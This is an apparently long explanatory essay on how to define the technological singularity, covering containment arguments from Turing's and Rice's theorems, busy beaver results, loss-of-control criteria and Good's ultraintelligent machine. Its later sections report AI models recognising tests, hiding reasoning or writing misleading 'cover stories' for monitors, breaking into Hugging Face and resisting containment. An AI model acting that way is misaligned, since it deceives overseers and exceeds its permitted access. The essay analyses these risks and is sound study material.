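Some programs finish and stop, while others run forever, often because a mistake makes them repeat the same loop. Programmers would like a checker that could read any program and determine which will happen. Just running the program is not enough, because one that is still running after a week might stop the next day or never.

Turing proved in 1937, before anyone had built an electronic general-purpose computer, that no such checker can exist. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) heard the proof from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953 and promptly forgot it. He later published a version only a few lines long in a letter to *The Computer Journal*:

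1. Suppose there is a checker, T, that always reaches an answer about any program, either "stops" or "runs forever", and is always right.
2. Write a program P that begins by asking T about P itself.
3. If T answers "stops", P goes into an endless loop. If T answers "runs forever", P stops.
4. Either way T is wrong about P, so T cannot exist.

P is simple. Anyone given an actual, imperfect checker could work out what P would do. For example, if the checker always answered "runs forever", P would stop at once. Every checker fails on some program, but the proof does not produce a single program that all checkers fail on.

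### From stopping to harming

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Under Rice's theorem, no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Printing "hello" is one such property. Given any program X, one can write a longer program that runs X with its output switched off and then prints "hello". The longer program prints "hello" exactly when X stops, so a method that could always tell whether a program prints "hello" would solve the halting problem. If a program that runs forever without output has the property, as with never printing "hello", the same argument works on the opposite property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

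In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to whether a program will harm people. They imagine a function, Harm(R, D), that returns "true" if running program R on data D from the outside world would harm people. A second function, Control(R, D), would let R run only if Harm returned "false".

They also assume that R's language contains an instruction, HarmHumans(), that harms people and finishes in a finite time. They need this assumption because harm depends on what a machine is connected to as well as on what it computes. For example, the output "open" is harmless on a screen but might not be if it controls the gates of a dam. They then describe a program that runs any program T on any input I, cut off from the world, and afterwards executes HarmHumans(). This program harms people exactly when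 T halts on I. A working Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such function can exist.

This covers programs in general, but a superintelligence would be one particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to it by assuming that it could simulate any program it received as input. If so, no method can predict what it would do on every input. But the same limit applies to a cheap laptop, which can also run any program. They point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app will not start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war.

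They also conclude from Rice's theorem that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, which would make the singularity hard to date. That conclusion does not follow from the theorem. Examiners can recognise a good mathematician without a method that would sort every possible brain.

### One method for all programs, or a proof about one

The theorems of Turing and Rice cannot be used to identify a singularity, because they have applied to every general-purpose computer since the 1940s. If the unpredictability they establish were enough for a singularity, it would have happened with the first such computer.

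Strictly speaking, the mathematical limits on predicting programs apply to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer that receives no new input must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. In principle, one could run it until that happens and see everything it will ever do. This is rarely practical, because even 1,000 bits of memory have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹.

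The theorems also allow proofs about particular programs. For any single program, either a checker that always answers "stops" or one that always answers "runs forever" is right, and the difficulty is proving which. A checker can also avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "don't know". A cautious controller could run only the programs it had proved safe, but this would block some harmless ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment in a way that excludes a controller that blocks every program it cannot prove safe. They call a machine containable only if the controller stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They have shown that no controller can always do both, but safety mainly requires that it never allow a harmful action. Their better, practical objection is that formal verification, which means proving that a program meets a specification,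 works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. A controller that blocked everything else would lose most of the benefits of a superintelligence.

### Tiny machines that took decades to predict

The busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962, gives an idea of how hard proofs about particular programs can be. Its players study Turing machines, which are extremely simple computers. A Turing machine works on a long tape of squares, each containing 0 or 1. It reads one square at a time, and its rules specify what to write there, which way to move and which internal state to enter next. Here are the rules of a machine with two states:

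| State | If the square contains 0 | If the square contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, halt |

The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros. It writes a 1 and moves right, then writes another and moves left. On the third step it reads the first 1 and moves left again. It then writes a third 1 and moves left, and writes a fourth and moves right. On the sixth step it reads a 1 in state B and halts. Every other two-state machine either halts within six steps or runs forever.

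The goal of the busy beaver game is to find the greatest number of steps that a machine with a given number of states can run, starting from a tape of zeros, before it halts. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), researchers had found by the end of the 1970s that the answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. No general method can produce these numbers for every size of machine, because it would solve the halting problem. One could run any machine for the maximum number of steps for its size, and if it was still running after that, it would never halt.

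In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A modern computer can easily run it to the end. But to prove that this was the longest run, somebody had to show that every five-state machine still running at that point would run forever. Allen Brady, who had published the proof for four states, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it for five.

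An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, determined the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that there are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, but that leaving out redundant ones reduces the number to 181,385,789. The members wrote programs called "deciders", each of which determines whether the machines in a large family halt and leaves the rest undecided. They verified the whole argument, including the deciders, with Coq, a proof checker like Lean.

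Most of the deciders look for a set of situations that the machine can never leave and in which it never halts. A machine that starts inside such a set runs forever, so nobody needs to follow its steps to find out whether it halts. Similarly, a chess player knows that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one, because every move keeps it on white.

None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop. A computer simulating a billion steps a second would take about 10³⁵ years to reach that loop, but a proof verified in Coq shows that Skelet #1 never halts. So some individual programs can be predicted despite Turing's theorem, even when simulating them as far as the predicted behavior would take far longer than a human lifetime.

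In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver game to illustrate how hard it would be to contain a superintelligence. At the time, researchers believed that about 40 five-state machines would run forever but had not proved it. They had settled every case by 2024. The comparison is still somewhat persuasive, because these machines have only ten rules each, while a large language model has billions of parameters.

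The five-state machines also show why unpredictability shouldn't be treated as a sign of intelligence, or of a machine that has broken free of its program. For decades nobody could predict how some of them would behave, even though they have no intelligence and, in the execution sense, do exactly what they were programmed to do.

### Six states and beyond

Nobody knows the answer for six states, but Blanchard and colleagues give a lower limit that is too large for ordinary notation. It can be described using two towers of powers, each of the form 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on. The first tower contains 65,536 twos, and the second contains as many twos as the value of the first. At least one six-state machine runs for more steps than the value of the second tower and then halts.

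According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts only if odd numbers ever outnumber even ones by more than two to one. This looks very unlikely because odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, but nobody has proved that it never happens.

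More capable AI is already making some of these programs predictable. The number of undecided machines fell from 964 to 797 between 8 and 30 September, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers. The same bulletin reports that Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. In September, nobody knew for certain whether it would halt. The proof that Alpöge and Claude found in November implies that it will run forever.

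Even a superintelligence could not settle some other cases. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, on which most of mathematics rests. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that nobody can then prove this from those axioms alone. A superintelligence could adopt stronger axioms, but the same problem would arise for a machine that searched for contradictions in them. Because this limit applies equally to every mind, it cannot explain why a superintelligence would be unpredictable to us in particular.

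### Small causes, missing shortcuts and ignorance

A system can be unpredictable even when no theorem about programs rules out predicting it. In his 1873 talk *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a system unstable if an infinitely small change in its present state can make a finite difference later. We cannot predict such a system if we know its present state only approximately. His examples of what he called "singular points" include a rock balanced on a mountainside, the spark that starts a forest fire and "the little word which sets the world a fighting".

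Maxwell applied the word "singular" to human affairs 85 years before Ulam's memoir, but in a sense almost opposite to a single turning point. He thought that beings of higher rank had more singular points. He also thought these points were isolated and took up no appreciable part of life, so people could often predict human conduct, especially that of crowds.

Better machines would help only a little with this kind of unpredictability. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. That takes ten doublings, or 20 days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would add 20 days, and a further thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more.

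Maxwell described a better response with the example of gun-cotton, an explosive. Chemists mainly tried to make a kind that had never gone off by itself, even with slight irregularities in manufacture and storage, rather than predict when it would. Engineers can likewise build programs simple enough to verify, instead of trying to predict what any program somebody happens to write will do.

The physicist and programmer Stephen Wolfram has argued that some processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that even a more intelligent mind could find no quicker way to learn what they will do than to run them. If a lamp switches on or off every second, a formula gives its state after a million seconds. For Antihydra's sequence, nobody knows a formula that says whether the millionth number is odd, so the only known way to find out is to work through the numbers before it.

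Even when a process is irreducible, so that its result can't be predicted in fewer steps, a faster computer can still finish those steps before the real process does. If testers have a copy of an AI model, its inputs and its random draws, they can find out what it will do by running the copy first. Predicting what it will do in the world is harder, because they may not know what inputs it will receive. Some irreducible processes can also be predicted in outline. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found some whose large-scale behaviour they could forecast with a simpler model that ignored small details.

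Learned models are also hard to predict because people don't fully understand why they act as they do. No theorem makes this ignorance permanent. Better methods of interpreting models would reduce it, and larger or stranger models could increase it. Of all these sources of unpredictability, it is the most likely to grow sharply as machines become more able. It is therefore a better place than the theorems of Turing and Rice for a defender of the predictability criterion to look for a change that might happen at a particular time.

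### Yampolskiy's proof that AI is unpredictable

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" what an intelligent system will do to achieve its objectives, even when we know its final goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

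Yampolskiy mentions Rice's theorem and Wolfram's irreducibility before giving this proof, but the proof uses neither. It depends on the claim that anyone who can predict a mind's decisions must be as smart as that mind, which is close to Vinge's premise that humans cannot model a mind greater than their own. The proof therefore gives people who doubt Vinge's premise no new reason to accept it.

The step is also open to doubt because someone who ran a copy of the superintelligence in advance could learn its decisions without becoming any smarter. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy, not the person, made the prediction, but this hardly matters in practice as long as people know the decision before the machine acts on it. A machine also does not have to be smarter than us to be unpredictable. Yampolskiy quotes the observation that a less competent AI might surprise people by searching among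 options they find difficult to handle.

Even if we accept the proof, it shows only that a person would mispredict some of the machine's decisions. Yampolskiy allows that statistical predictions could still be better than chance. The argument also applies between humans. A beginner cannot consistently predict a grandmaster's moves, yet nobody would call that a singularity, so this kind of unpredictability is not enough for one.

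We can be certain that a machine will never do a particular thing even if we cannot predict what it will do instead. The beginner knows that the grandmaster's white-square bishop will never legally land on a black square. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible therefore does not follow. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about harm from a large language model, and it may never be practical, because "harm" is far harder to define than the colour of a square and the model is far more complicated than a bishop. But these difficulties come from particular machines and definitions, and neither Turing's theorem nor Yampolskiy's proof shows that they are impossible to overcome.

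## Loss of human control as the defining mark

People can live with an unpredictable machine as long as somebody can correct it or switch it off. Under the control criterion, the singularity comes when people lose that power. Encyclopedias now commonly describe the singularity this way, as the point where technological growth accelerates "beyond human control".

### From Turing's forecast to the encyclopedias

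Turing expected machines to take control long before anyone called this a singularity. In a talk from about 1951, he argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, since they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that Butler's machines never take control. A scholar in the novel only predicts that they will, and the people of Erewhon are alarmed enough to destroy most of their machines.

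In a 1951 BBC broadcast, Turing imagined that people might keep control of superior machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought the human species would feel greatly humbled even then. He evidently did not assume that people would lose control of machines as soon as machines surpassed them.

Turing and Butler wrote about machines, whereas the encyclopedia wording is about technological growth in general. According to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), the fear of losing control of technology in general was common in that decade. The microbiologist René Dubos thought that in theory technology could not escape human control, but that in practice it was already following a largely independent course. The critic Lewis Mumford feared what he called the "megamachine", a union of technology and bureaucracy. Earlier megamachines had depended on people, who sometimes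 disobeyed, and Mumford believed automation had removed this weakness.

If the singularity is the point where nobody directs technology as a whole, then going by Dubos's remark, it happened in the 1960s at the latest. It may not even have a date, because no person or government has ever had that control to lose. Loss of control makes more sense as a criterion if it concerns particular machines, or whether people can still get what they want in a world full of machines.

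### What control consists of

People control any machine only if they know what it is doing, can change or stop it, act in time, and want to act. A driver heading for a wall, for example, keeps control of the car only if she sees the wall, has working brakes, presses them soon enough, and wants to stop.

Wiener pointed out in 1960 that being able to stop a machine is not enough to control it. He compared paralysis with locomotor ataxia. Patients with locomotor ataxia have healthy muscles, but they cannot stand up either, because they cannot reliably sense where their limbs are. Likewise, someone with a working off switch may not know when to use it.

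Wanting to act is the least obvious part. A driver who chooses not to brake still controls her car, but a group can fail to stop something that every member would like to stop. Suppose two companies each earn 5 (the numbers are invented) if both hold back a risky machine and 3 if both use it. If only one uses it, that company earns 8 and the other earns 1. Each company earns more by using the machine, whatever the other does (8 rather than 5, or 3 rather than 1). Both therefore use it and earn 3, though both would prefer 5. Each can switch off its own machine at any time, but together they have lost control of the outcome.

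It therefore matters whose control we mean, and over what. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that many writers on the subject never define control. Their own definition is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is a matter of degree. It is also relative, because one person may have it when another does not, and someone may lose it at one level but keep it at a higher one. An airline passenger, for example, cannot control the rudder but can control where she goes on holiday. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose some control to AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and that this has been possible for a long time.

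### Wiener's bottle factory

Wiener worried mainly that people might understand a machine only after it had finished its task, when it was too late to act. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner learns six months too late that he should have stopped production, and goes bankrupt with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy.

The condition for acting in time is simple:

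time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

Suppose a factory makes 40,000 more bottles a day than it sells, and more than 3 million unsold bottles would ruin its owner. He has 75 days to switch it off. If his accounts reveal the surplus only after 180 days, he will have 7.2 million unsold bottles and be ruined, even though the off switch worked all along. With monthly accounts, he could have stopped at 1.2 million. But if the factory made and sold bottles ten times as fast, he would have only seven and a half days, and monthly accounts would also come too late.

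An obvious remedy is a sensor that halts the production line when the warehouse is full. It works as fast as the factory does, but the owner gives up part of his control to a second machine and depends on having set it correctly. Wiener similarly argued that the makers of any machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

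His gravest example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to practise on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring in those games differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. That loss would be harder to recover from than the failure of a bottle factory, whose owner could start another business.

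### Control without prediction, and prediction without control

Losing control is different from losing the ability to predict, and a machine can have either problem without the other.

| | People can stop it | People cannot stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can foresee what it will do** | A thermostat | A firework rocket, once lit |
| **People cannot foresee what it will do** | A chess engine with an off switch | A computer worm that spreads faster than people can remove it |

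A beginner cannot predict a strong chess engine's moves but can end the game at any time by closing the program. A firework, by contrast, behaves predictably, but nobody can stop it once it has launched. Under the predictability criterion, the singularity is the point where people can no longer predict what machines will do, whereas under the control criterion it is the point where people can no longer stop them.

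Being able to predict what a machine will do partly makes up for being unable to stop it, and vice versa. If people know what an unstoppable device will do, they can decide beforehand whether to start it, and can stand well back. An unpredictable device is less dangerous if they can stop it at once. Neither safeguard is available when a machine is both unpredictable and unstoppable, which is probably why popular accounts of the singularity so often mention both traits.

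The firework also shows that losing control of just any machine is not enough for a singularity. A cannonball can't be controlled after it is fired either, and the first one did not bring about a singularity. The loss must at least affect humanity as a whole, but even that is not sufficient. The film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) features a Doomsday Machine, which would automatically destroy life on Earth after a nuclear attack and which nobody can disarm. It is entirely predictable and needs no intelligence. If it went off, human affairs would not continue as before, but hardly anyone would call that a technological singularity.

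### Losing control to a stupid machine

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak the security of computer networks was, and did not intend to do damage. To avoid overloading a computer, the worm first checked whether a copy was already running there. But a programmer could have kept the worm out by making the computer always report that one was, so Morris had the worm install another copy every seventh time it received that report.

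Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would query each computer. A computer queried 70 times in an hour would gain ten more copies, and each copy would then look for other computers to infect. About 6,000 machines across the United States slowed down or crashed, by a rough guess at the time. When Morris saw this, he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the worm had clogged the network and the message reached many people too late.

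Morris knew how to stop the worm and wanted to, but he couldn't reach the infected computers or act in time. The worm had no intelligence, and in the execution sense it did exactly what he had programmed it to do. Morris lost control of it, but humanity did not, because other programmers analyzed it and got rid of it within days.

Two programs can also produce a runaway without being designed to spread. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop recalls that in April 2011 two Amazon sellers were using programs to set their prices for Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. One program charged 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other charged about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268, which would take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. The book's price reached $23,698,655.93.

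Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, believes computers will never match the human mind because they lack consciousness, genuine understanding and mathematical insight. In his view, a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than that AI alone, so the singularity will never come. He still thinks autonomous machines threaten human existence, through what he calls "artificial stupidity". In 2010 South Korea installed robots with machine guns along its border with North Korea, and people controlled them remotely from a command centre. Bishop fears opposing forces of more independent robots could turn a minor border incursion into a nuclear confrontation.

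The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against Bishop's claim about insight. But his warning does not depend on that claim, because a chain of automatic reactions can happen too fast for the people in charge to control, whether or not the machines understand anything. If loss of control defines the singularity, Bishop is predicting a possible singularity while denying that there will be one. The fault seems to lie with that definition, because he uses "singularity" in its usual sense, for an event that involves superior intelligence, and he can consistently deny such an event while fearing disaster from inferior machines.

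### An obedient superintelligence

The criterion also has trouble with the opposite case, a superintelligence that obeys a well-run human government. Suppose it cures most diseases, designs cheap and clean power stations, and doubles the size of the economy every year. It explains each plan before carrying it out, and stops whenever the government tells it to. Within a decade human life would have changed beyond recognition, and much of what the optimists hoped for would have come true, but there would have been no singularity by the control criterion.

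One could reply that this case is impossible. Wiener thought that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and gave the example of clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome, who must often have dominated their less intelligent masters. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a Greek slave had interests of his own before he was enslaved, while a machine might have no aim except to serve. I. J. Good thought a docile superintelligence was conceivable, since his hopes for it depended on its being docile.

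Wiener's example is more convincing as a point about taking advice from machines. Suppose the government approves 10,000 of the machine's plans a day and can properly understand about ten. It can still refuse any of them, but it no longer knows what the machine is doing, and after years of good results it may not want to refuse. Its control would then be a formality, even though the machine never disobeyed. The government could avoid this by approving only the plans it understands, but it would give up most of the benefits.

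### How much loss is enough

Researchers who study AI risks have had to decide how serious a loss of control must be before it counts. An AI policy specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum" and technically includes a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails. If that were enough to mark the singularity, it would have happened several years ago.

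The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets a much higher threshold for loss of control. It defines the term as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to "operate outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires less. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it describes the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and it does not require that this ability be hard to regain.

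The condition about recovery matters for the events of 2026. The safety report listed three things that would have to coincide: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. In February, it judged that no current system was capable enough. In September, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

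The panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, restrict or halt an AI system that acts by itself. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models for a while by that definition, but not by the safety report's, because people halted the incident. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it rejects the successful halt as evidence that people could stop more capable systems.

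Regular drills, in which people order machines to stop and record how many obey, could make the criterion measurable. If a system obeyed all of 1,000 orders, and the drills were a fair sample of real use, we could be 95% confident that it disobeys fewer than 0.3% of them, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For a system that receives a million orders a day, that still allows nearly 3,000 failures a day. A worse problem is that the drills may not be a fair sample. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so a model might stop in every drill but not in real use.

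Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already doubt that their companies' most advanced models can be controlled. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources say that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem has a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

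The details in Mills's report are more about whether people would know they should stop a machine, and would want to, than about whether they could. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. The most advanced internal models now show less of this reasoning, and sources said that some hide it entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. Several employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, which raises doubt about whether those executives would want to stop a machine.

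OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and pointed out that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Outsiders cannot check what anonymous sources say about unreleased models, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, neither of the replies Mills quotes disputes the account of the tests. The companies also keep an important form of control, since they can decide not to release a model or not to train the next one. By Mills's account, the internal models have not yet surpassed humans in virtually every field. If that is right, there are already serious doubts about control, even though superintelligence does not yet exist.

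### Losing control slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without the decisive moment that stories usually include, such as a machine refusing to shut down. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. People earn most of the money they spend by working, so their influence as consumers also depends largely on their work being needed.

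If machines do the work better and more cheaply, companies and states no longer depend on people to do it. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to one that does not. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. These pressures reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and culture. In the milder version of this loss of control, people stay comfortable but have less and less say in the economy. In the severe version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

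Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough to prevent this. Every machine could obey its owner throughout, as in the earlier example, where both companies keep their off switches. Mumford had a similar fear in the 1960s, since he too thought large systems had stayed human partly because they needed people who could refuse.

Such a process need not have a date that stands out. Suppose the share of important decisions that people make falls by 7% of its current value every year. It halves in about ten years and falls to a tenth in about 32, but each year looks much like the one before. Choosing a half or a tenth as the point where control ends would be arbitrary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the danger in levels up to a fundamental breakdown of control, but it also predicts that the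 loss will be gradual.

If people lost control slowly, there might still be a last day on which they could have reversed the process. They might not notice it pass, just as an astronaut falling into a large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the event horizon. It might never be possible to establish the date, because that would require knowing what people could have achieved if they had tried, and two observers with the same evidence could easily disagree about that.

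Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. These scenarios include feedback that makes things worse, but not strikes, bans or political movements that might slow or reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that those who resist will lose out to those who do not. This argument is more convincing for a single company than for a country with angry voters.

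Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by people's expectation of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives. The Erewhonians' destruction of their machines would be an example. Such a break might be easy to date, but it would mark when people fought for control rather than when they lost it.

### Whether the definition assumes a bad outcome

The control criterion seems to make the singularity bad by definition. People who look forward to it expect an end to disease and ageing, and they do not see themselves as hoping for humanity to lose control. If "singularity" means loss of control, they and the people who fear the singularity are no longer arguing about the same event.

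Losing control is not always bad, however. Parents gradually lose control of their children, and most are glad of it. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not, so some kinds of control over AI may be undesirable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that even a permanent loss would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, though it predicts less than ideal futures. The definition therefore requires only that people no longer decide the outcome. Many would consider that a harm in itself, but others might accept it if the machines treated them well.

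A more positive argument for the criterion is that loss of control would explain why the singularity could not be reversed. While people can direct and stop their machines, they can correct mistakes and keep some control over history, but if they lose that ability, whatever the machines do next may be permanent. This fits the idea of a turning point after which human affairs could not continue as before, and it explains why the criterion matters to people who care little about forecasts or test scores.

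But losing control of something is different from being unable to reverse it. Morris lost control of his worm, and other people removed it within days. People could also deliberately, and with full control, do something that nobody could undo, such as altering human genes in ways that spread through the whole population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* must state the difficulty of regaining control as a separate condition, because losing control does not imply it. If the singularity is a turning point because it is irreversible, an obedient superintelligence that permanently changed human life would also qualify, even though people could have stopped it at any time.

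## Definitions by level of ability

The ability criterion requires only that machines pass a stated level of ability, usually the human level, whether or not people can stop them. An obedient superintelligence would therefore bring about the singularity, but a runaway computer worm would not.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The classic definition comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better machines and set off an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

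Writers often leave out Good's proviso that the machine be docile. Barrat complains about this in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and organism.earth's page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* cuts Good's sentence off just before the proviso. The proviso shows that Good treated ability and control as separate. If an ultraintelligent machine had to be docile by definition, he would not have needed to add it.

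Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. In Vinge's view, the machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The comparison is imperfect, because rabbits did not design humans or have any say in what humans would want. Even if Vinge was right, loss of control would be a consequence of the machine's ability, so Good's definition would not need to change.

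Good later changed his mind about the consequences. He began his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He now thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine did not depend on either forecast.

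Good had outlined how such a machine might be built three years before he defined it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, so here too he treated control as a separate matter for people to arrange.

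In Good's sketch, most of the difficulty lies in getting from a lizard to a baby, and getting from an ordinary baby to a genius takes little more. If that is right, it hardly matters which human we use to set the threshold, because machines will pass the least and most intelligent people at nearly the same time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known modern definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) restates it, saying that a superintelligence far outperforms human minds in "virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" makes this easier to satisfy than Good's definition. A machine that far outperformed everyone at everything except writing sonnets would meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's.

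A third version sets the threshold lower still. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) defines a "weak singularity" as the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence by any amount. His "strong" singularity concerns runaway growth. He points out that machines could reach the weak singularity even if progress were steady or slowing.

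### Why many people prefer this criterion

The ability criterion defines the singularity by a cause, while the predictability and control criteria define it by effects that cause might have. The ability criterion excludes a nuclear war and the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove* because neither involves a superior mind. It can also apply to enhanced humans. In 1962, I. J. Good thought that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would be specially bred men and women.

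A definition based on ability can also be tested, at least in principle, by giving people and machines the same task and comparing the results. We don't first have to agree on whether the machine is conscious or whether its programmers foresaw what it did. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good or bad, so people who hope for the singularity and people who dread it can mean the same event.

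Reaching a given level of machine ability may cause a turning point in human affairs, but does not guarantee one. Suppose a company built a machine that met Good's definition and kept it switched off. Machines would have passed the stated level, but human affairs would continue as before. Defenders of the criterion can reply that such a machine would not stay unused for long, which is plausible given how strongly companies and countries compete. But that reply depends on how people would behave as well as on what the machine can do.

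### How the choice of measure moves the date

Kendiukhov concedes that the weak singularity is ambiguous, because there are many ways to measure machine intelligence and compare it with human intelligence. His example uses processor speed, which he calls a crude measure. Estimates of the human brain's speed range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations per second, with a median of 10¹⁹. The fastest computers of the time performed about 10¹⁷, and he assumed that speeds doubled every 18 months.

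On the median estimate, the fastest computers in 2020 had to become 100 times faster to match the brain. That takes between six and seven doublings, or about ten years, which puts the weak singularity at around 2030. On the lowest estimate, computers overtook the brain in about 2002 and were some 3,000 times faster by 2020. On the highest, they would need nearly 27 doublings from 2020 and would catch up in about 2060. The same definition and trend therefore give dates almost 60 years apart.

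Measuring what machines can do is better than measuring how fast they calculate, but ability is not a single quantity. Results from 2026 show that a machine's abilities can differ widely even within one subject.

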